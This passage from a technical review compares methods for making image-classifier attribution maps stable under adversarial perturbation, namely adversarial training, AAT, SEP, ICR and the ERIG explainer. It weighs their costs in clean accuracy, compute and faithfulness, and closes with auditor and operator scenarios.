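| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.9, 32%, 29.1% | 8.0, 33%, 29.7% | 36.3, 48%, 29.3% |
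| ResNet-18, MNIST | 778, 15%, 94.6% | 59, 36%, 91.6% | 8,249, 12%, 94.0% |
| ConvNet, Fashion-MNIST | 274, 29%, 74.0% | 22, 37%, 86.8% | 995, 45%, 76.9% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 13.2, 39%, 23.8% | 7.9, 46%, 23.3% | 16.4, 39%, 15.3% |

In the top three rows, the final loss differs between flat and sharp SEP by a factor of 5 to 139, while adversarial accuracy differs by about 3 points or less. ResNet-18 on MNIST is the clearest case, because flat and sharp SEP also differ widely in the share removed. A map can therefore become much easier or harder for an attacker to copy while adversarial accuracy barely changes.

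The bottom two rows are exceptions. On MobileNet, sharp SEP lowered adversarial accuracy by 8.5 points and clean accuracy by 16. On Fashion-MNIST, flat SEP raised adversarial accuracy by 13 points, but the adversarial accuracies on that dataset are suspect. Flat SEP classified 86.8% of attacked images correctly but only 69.9% of clean ones, and plain adversarial training classified 74.0% and 62.9%. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so a working attack cannot leave accuracy higher than on clean images. PGD must have failed on many of those images, or the networks had learned to recognize its perturbations.

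Another problem is that the loss measures how close an attacked map gets to its target, rather than how far it moves from where it started. Flat SEP trains maps to stay stable under noise, which is effectively attribution-robust training, yet Tiejin Chen and colleagues conclude that it makes explanations less robust. Its maps spread over more pixels, so the maps of different images are more alike and the attack starts closer to its target. Suppose an attack reduces the distance between a map and its target from 10 units to 6 in one network, and from 3 to 2 in another. The first network looks three times as robust by final distance, but its map moved at least 4 units, while the other network's map may have moved only 1. Top-k intersection and Kendall's correlation compare a map with its own earlier state, and by that definition of stability flat SEP could be the more stable method. Tiejin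 Chen and colleagues report neither measure.

Every SEP network also learned to label PGD images, since the adversarial loss stayed in the objective throughout. The experiments therefore show that two networks can have nearly equal adversarial accuracy and very different maps, as the seven starting weights also showed. The experiments don't show how robust the labels would be if the map term were used without the adversarial loss.

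### Which direction has more support

Experiments give more support to the claim that robust predictions lead to stable maps than to the reverse. Adversarial training raised both top-k intersection and Kendall's correlation in eight of nine comparisons, while AAT produced stable maps but left most of its classifiers' labels almost unprotected against attack. The evidence that robust predictions lead to stable maps is strongest for IG maps of photographs under untargeted attacks and mixed for gradient maps of digits. For targeted attacks, it depends on whether one measures the final distance or the share of the distance removed.

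The proofs show that stable attributions imply robust predictions, for a different measure of stability. If the 1-norm change in a complete map is small enough, the label cannot change. No such theorem shows that a robust label implies a stable map, because completeness ties only the sum of the scores to the output. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues perturbed ImageNet photographs of one subject until the explanation map closely matched that of another, for instance giving a dog's photograph the map of a cat, while the network's outputs stayed almost exactly the same. Without a separate limit on its curvature, a classifier whose outputs were this steady under every perturbation in the budget could still have maps that change this much.

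## What do stable explanations cost?

Training can stabilize attribution maps with little loss of clean accuracy, but the methods that do so protect only the maps. On Restricted ImageNet, AAT, which adds a penalty on map changes to ordinary training, lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 9.1. However, AAT's labels had almost no robustness to attack. Methods that also make labels robust usually lower clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training does, and sometimes more.

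### Three ways to read the link

If training for stable maps also made labels robust, a developer could get both from one training objective. A network trained only for stable maps should then resist label attacks, and an adversarial loss should add little robustness.

The link between stable attributions and robust predictions could also be a drawback. If the only way to stabilize attribution maps is to do what adversarial training does, anyone who wants trustworthy explanations has to accept lower clean accuracy and much longer training, even where nobody attacks the labels. If so, every network with stable maps should have both drawbacks.

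If stable attribution maps and robust labels are separate properties, each with its own tradeoffs, then some method should produce stable maps with only a small tradeoff and leave the labels about as easy to attack as before.

The completeness bounds are compatible with all three readings. They guarantee that the label stays the same if the right map changes little enough, but they don't specify how much accuracy or compute a network must give up to keep the change that small.

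### Clean accuracy

Ivankay et al. and Chen et al. each trained four kinds of network: ordinary, adversarially trained, trained with a map penalty alone, and trained with both a map penalty and an adversarial loss. The table shows how many points of clean accuracy each of the last three lost compared with the ordinary network.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training | Map penalty alone | Map penalty and adversarial loss |
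|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 0.5 | AAT 1.0 | AdvAAT 0.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 4.4 | AAT 1.7 | AdvAAT 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 9.6 | AAT 16.2 | AdvAAT 17.7 |
| GTSRB | 98.5% | 3.6 | AAT 2.9 | AdvAAT 6.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 89.1% | 9.1 | AAT 0.7 | AdvAAT 8.9 |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 0.8 | IG-NORM 0.4 | IG-SUM-NORM 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 5.1 | IG-NORM 5.7 | IG-SUM-NORM 5.4 |
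| GTSRB | 98.6% | 1.0 | IG-NORM 1.6 | IG-SUM-NORM 2.9 |
| Flower | 86.8% | 2.9 | IG-NORM 1.5 | IG-SUM-NORM 4.4 |

The attribution-map penalty alone reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial training did in five of the nine rows. Combining it with an adversarial loss reduced accuracy more than adversarial training did in eight of the nine, though the difference on MNIST was tiny. These results are hard to reconcile with a single accuracy loss that covers both goals, since a developer who wants both stable explanations and robust predictions usually gives up some accuracy for each.

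Restricted ImageNet gives the strongest evidence that stable attributions and robust predictions reduce clean accuracy by different amounts. In 10,000 clean images, AAT would make about 70 more mistakes than the ordinary network, and adversarial training about 910 more. AAT's maps were at least as stable as those from adversarial training. The gap likely arises because adversarial training makes a network give up features that help on clean images but that a small perturbation can reverse, while AAT lets it keep using them as long as the pattern of the map stays steady.

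On CIFAR-10, the map penalty cut AAT's accuracy from 89.9% to 73.7%, a larger drop than adversarial training caused, and AAT's predicted labels were still easy to attack. Ivankay and colleagues used their heaviest penalty there, with a weight $\lambda$ of 2, compared with 0.5 to 1.5 on the other datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, they found that stability stopped improving once $\lambda$ passed 1, so a lighter penalty might have preserved some accuracy on CIFAR-10. It probably would not have prevented the whole drop, because AdvAAT lost 17.7 points there with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

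Chen and colleagues call their accuracy losses, which ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 points, very small. The losses were largest on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training lost almost as much. Compared with the ordinary network, IG-NORM mislabeled two more of the 136 Flower test images and adversarial training mislabeled four more, a difference too small to show which method loses more accuracy.

The best support for the view that stable explanations and robust predictions involve the same loss of accuracy comes from Int, which limits 1-norm changes in complete maps for all classes. On the larger CIFAR-10 network of Boopathy and colleagues, Int lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and adversarial training by 4.5, and Int's predictions were more robust. Adding an adversarial loss to Int increased the drop in clean accuracy to 10 points and added another 5 points of adversarial accuracy at the perturbation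 budget used in training. But on their small MNIST network, Int lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and adversarial training by only 2. With only 200 test images, the smaller differences mean little.

### Training time

Every step of a PGD attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. Adversarial training with ten attack steps therefore needs about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training.

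Penalties on IG maps multiply this again, because each attack step needs a gradient for every segment of the path, plus second derivatives.

On a small MNIST network, Boopathy and colleagues found that the IG-based methods took at least four times as long per epoch (one pass through the training data) as Int, even with the IG approximation cut to five segments. Int is already much slower than ordinary training because it runs its own attack at every update. Because of the extra computing time, they did not train wide ResNets with the IG-based methods.

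AAT lost little accuracy on Restricted ImageNet but needed a lot of compute. It computes IG maps inside a seven-step attack for every batch, and Ivankay and colleagues trained on six data-center GPUs. In 2020 it looked plausible that stable explanations required this kind of heavy compute, because most training methods for stable maps needed either an attack in the training loop or second derivatives.

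### Stable maps from a larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues avoided both by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from one small batch of images at a time, and for a ResNet-50 they raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.5. They call the approach implicit curvature regularization (ICR) because the objective contains no penalty.

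The idea is that large updates overshoot in places where the loss curves sharply, so training can settle only where it is flat enough. For a learning rate $\eta$, earlier work on a simplified loss gives the ceiling

$$\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta) \le \frac{2}{\eta},$$

where $G_\theta$ approximates the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, and the trace adds up its curvature in all directions. The ceiling is 400 at a rate of 0.005 and 4 at a rate of 0.5.

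That limits curvature with respect to the weights, while a gradient map depends on the pixels. A second inequality connects the two:

$$c(x)\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x z\|_2^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta z\|_F^2 .$$

Here $z$ is the list of class scores, and $c(x)$ compares the strength of the signal in each layer with that layer's weights and its sensitivity to the pixels. A layer multiplies its input by its weights, so a network that reacts mildly to small changes in its weights tends to do the same for small changes in its input. Together, the two inequalities limit the largest curvature with respect to the pixels to about $2/(c\,\eta)$.

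A network with a lower ceiling can still have higher curvature. With $c = 1$, a network trained at the small rate could have a curvature of 2, far below its ceiling of 400, and one trained at the large rate a curvature of 3, just below its ceiling of 4. Mehrpanah and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on trained networks staying close to the ceiling on weight curvature. They cite evidence for this but present it as an average trend, which may fail early in training or with other optimizers.

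Their main experiments used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They measured the sensitivity of gradient maps as roughly $2 \sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle by which an attack turns the map. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to about 36 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
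|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Explicit curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| One-step adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother function in place of ReLU after training (softplus for ResNet-50, GELU for ViT) | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| ICR | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

ICR gave maps about as stable as those from the explicit penalty, and its accuracy was within a point of the penalty's. The penalty made training about four times slower than ordinary training, while ICR gave stability with no extra passes through the network and six more points of accuracy. This is strong evidence, at least for gradient maps on this dataset, against the view that stable explanations require slower training and lower accuracy.

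Part of the accuracy gain may come from a weak baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose a small learning rate for the ordinary network so that every rival method could train at the same rate, and they stopped training once the loss reached a set level. A better-tuned ordinary network might narrow the six-point gap.

The row for adversarial training doesn't show the method's usual drawbacks. The perturbation budget was 0.0001 for the ResNet-50 and 0.001 for the transformer, about 300 and 30 times smaller than the usual 8/255. Training also used a single attack step, which avoided most of the usual compute.

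The results were weaker on other data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ICR reduced the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.35 to 0.24. Adversarial training reduced it further, to 0.18, while the explicit penalty raised it to 0.57. ICR also made IG maps slightly less stable (0.14 against 0.11). On STL10, a smaller set of photographs, ICR barely helped a small transformer (0.65 against 0.69 without it). Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of training images.

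The ICR experiments did not include attacks on the predicted labels, so we know ICR's drawbacks and its effect on attributions, but not whether it also protects the labels. There is some reason to hope it does, because the second inequality limits the slope of the class scores, and a higher learning rate did shrink the gradients in the experiments. Small gradients were the main protection in the experiments of Noack and colleagues and in GradNorm. But the classification margin could shrink along with the gradient, which would leave the label no safer. The sensitivity measure can't settle this because it records only the direction of the attribution map, not its length.

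### The limit for softmax attention

Vision transformers split an image into patches, and each attention layer computes weights for how much each patch draws on the others. Softmax makes each set of weights sum to one. Many users read the attention weights as an attribution map, and for such maps the larger learning rate had the opposite of its intended effect.

The reason is entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread over the patches. With two patches, an attacker who can put all the weight on either one can move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the layer can only produce weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the attacker can move them by at most 0.28. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that this limit falls as the layer's minimum entropy rises. A large learning rate lowers the minimum entropy and so raises the limit.

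They tested this with attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one map. On Imagenette, ICR raised rollout's sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.35, and the explicit curvature penalty raised it to 0.30. When they removed the softmax, so that the weights no longer had to add up to one, ICR lowered rollout's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17.

This repair has drawbacks. The softmax-free transformer trained with ICR was still more sensitive than the ordinary softmax one, 0.17 against 0.12. Maps that combine attention with gradients became less stable, with a rise from 0.73 to 1.01. Developers also can't reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers. Of the activation functions that Mehrpanah and colleagues tried inside the attention layer, only GELU gave the benefit.

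### Changing the explainer and leaving the model alone

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, steadied the map without training anything. Their method, ERIG, follows the same straight path as IG. At each of $K$ steps along it, ERIG shares out the change in the model's output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among the pixels:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^{(k)}\, \delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)} ,$$

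where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at that step. The temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the shares spread. If two pixels have gradients of 1 and 2, they get 27% and 73% of the change at $\tau = 3$, and 47.5% and 52.5% at $\tau = 30$. The shares add up to one at every step, so the map is complete, like IG's.

Myana and colleagues bound how far a small perturbation $\eta$ of the image can move the map. To a first approximation,

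$$\|\Delta\phi\|_2 \;\le\; \Big(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g |\Gamma|\Big)\|\eta\|_2 \;+\; \frac{L_f^2 L_g |\Gamma|}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\|_2 ,$$

where $L_f$ limits the slope of the model's output, $L_g$ limits how fast the gradient changes, and $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path. With $L_f = 2$, $L_g = 0.5$ and $|\Gamma| = 4$, the two terms are 3 and 4 times the size of the perturbation at $\tau = 1$, and 3 and 0.13 times at $\tau = 30$. The temperature can shrink the second term as far as one likes, but only a change to the model can shrink the first.

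On ResNet-101, the largest change in the attribution map under 50 random perturbations per image was about 8,000 times smaller for ERIG than for IG. Much of that difference may come from scale, because a map that spreads its total over many pixels has tiny entries, so changes in it are tiny too. On a measure that divides by the size of the map, ERIG was better by a factor of 28 on the same network. On a vision transformer, it was better by a factor of 4 on that measure, compared with about 1,600 on the raw one. Random perturbations are also a mild test, though Myana and colleagues report that the advantage held for directions an attacker chose.

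Computing an ERIG map takes at most about 25% longer per step than computing an IG map. Because the network is the same, its clean accuracy doesn't change and its predicted labels are exactly as easy to attack as before.

### A stable map can be wrong

A map is faithful if its scores reflect what the network uses. Chen and colleagues concede that a robust attribution may be incorrect, but add that nobody can trust a model with a brittle one. Even a network that no longer works can have stable maps. The ResNet-50 with softplus swapped in after training had a map sensitivity of 0.00 but an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), naively minimizing a map's sensitivity leads to a constant map. ERIG's maps also become constant at very high temperatures, where every pixel gets an equal share whatever the picture shows. The ordinary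 softmax transformer of Mehrpanah and colleagues came close to such uniformity, with an average attention entropy of 5.26 out of a possible 5.27.

A map that is too unstable is also unfaithful to the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that a map much more sensitive than the model must have at least a certain amount of error. Error here means the gap between the output change the map predicts for a given input change and the actual output change. Suppose we make the same change to two nearby images. If the maps' predictions differ by 5 but the model's actual responses differ by at most 2, the two errors must add up to at least 3, so at least one map is off by at least 1.5. Stabilizing a map can therefore make it more accurate, until it is no more sensitive than the model.

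Past that point, making explanations more stable may make them less faithful. The gradient of $f(x) = |x|$ is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, so a small move from $x = 0.1$ to −0.1 flips it. Averaging the gradient over random noise between −1 and 1, as SmoothGrad does with noisy copies of an image, gives 0.1 and −0.1 at those two points. The smoothed score is ten times steadier, but it makes $x$ look almost irrelevant where the output changes as fast as $x$ does. Tan and Tian ask in the title of their 2023 paper, which *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) cites, whether an explanation can be made robust without becoming less faithful.

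ERIG can give wrong attributions even for a linear model. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), so the output rises by 2. IG gives $x_1$ a score of 3 and $x_2$ a score of −1, which is exactly what each contributed. ERIG squares the gradients, so each feature gets half of the rise, a score of 1. It splits the change in output equally for every input to this model, and here it gives $x_2$ a positive score even though $x_2$ lowered the output.

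The usual tests of faithfulness may not detect this. The insertion test reveals pixels in order of their scores and measures how fast the network's confidence rises. The deletion test removes them in the same order and measures how fast it falls. On these and a similar measure, ERIG was on average only 0.44% ahead of the strongest rival, so the tests detected no loss of faithfulness from its stability. But *EvalAttAI* (2023), which studied whether robust networks are easier to explain, concluded that insertion and deletion may not be reliable measures of faithfulness.

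The result can also depend on how the test treats noise. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths explanations by approximating the median of many maps computed under random changes. Smoothing slightly lowered the scores of some explanation methods on traditional faithfulness tests but raised them significantly on tests that allow for noise. The paper suggests that the unsmoothed maps had fitted artifacts that the network uses but that disappear under small changes. Smoothed maps would therefore be worse for a user who wants to know everything the network uses, including artifacts.

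Retraining the model may avoid part of the conflict between faithfulness and stability. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, adversarial retraining can improve both, because a network with smooth gradients has stable gradient maps without any smoothing afterward. However, the maps then describe the retrained network, which may be less accurate than the original.

Another test compares the map with the object's outline. Myana and colleagues measured the overlap as the area that both cover, divided by the area that either covers. On ResNet-101, it averaged 0.16 for ERIG and 0.08 for IG. They did not test adversarially trained networks, so these figures don't show whether maps from such networks locate objects better. Overlap also doesn't measure faithfulness, because if a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water.

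### What an auditor and an operator have to pay for

Suppose an auditor reviews a bank's automatic credit decisions and accepts that they are the model's real output. An attacker could still alter the explanations, and Ivankay and colleagues give the example of one altered to name a person's race as the reason for a low score. The auditor needs attribution maps that are faithful and withstand such changes. The auditor doesn't need adversarial training, because robust labels would protect against a different attack.

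An auditor who cannot retrain the model can change the explainer, which takes slightly more computing time per decision. ERIG would be a poor choice for credit decisions, because they depend on whether a feature raised or lowered the score, and ERIG can get that direction wrong. Myana and colleagues also tested it only on images. The auditor has to run faithfulness tests as well as stability tests with any explainer.

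Adversarial training may not help if the bank will retrain the model. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attacked gradient maps on three datasets of records about people (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and counted how many of the top eight features stayed in the top eight.

| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training | 68.4% | 80.0% | 84.2% |
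| Softplus in place of ReLU | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.5% |
| R2ET without its curvature term | 97.5% | 100.0% | 91.0% |

R2ET is the paper's training method for stable rankings. Adversarial training left the top features no more stable than ordinary training did on any of the three datasets, and much less stable on Adult. Softplus, a change to the activation function, kept nearly all of the top features.

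None of this spending helps if the bank is the attacker. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite work in which researchers altered a model's weights to change its attribution maps. An auditor who suspects the bank of doing this has to pay for independent access to the model and its training.

If the operator of an image classifier is worried about attacks on both its predictions and its attribution maps, they have to target prediction robustness directly, in practice through adversarial training or a method that limits changes in all the class scores. Adversarial training usually makes the maps more stable too, so it provides some map stability without separate training.

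Making explanations more stable than adversarial training does involves further trade-offs. In Ivankay and colleagues' experiments on Restricted ImageNet, AdvAAT produced steadier maps than adversarial training at almost the same clean accuracy, but its adversarial accuracy was seven points lower, and training needed second derivatives. The hybrid of ART and adversarial training offered a better trade-off on CIFAR-10, where it improved both attribution and prediction robustness but lowered clean accuracy by two points. Singh and colleagues tested the robustness of its predictions only against PGD, so the operator should also plan to retest it with AutoAttack.

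Using a steadier explainer on an adversarially trained network might involve a smaller tradeoff than either alternative, since it would leave both accuracies unchanged. The operator would have to test that combination, because Myana and colleagues ran ERIG only on networks without adversarial training.
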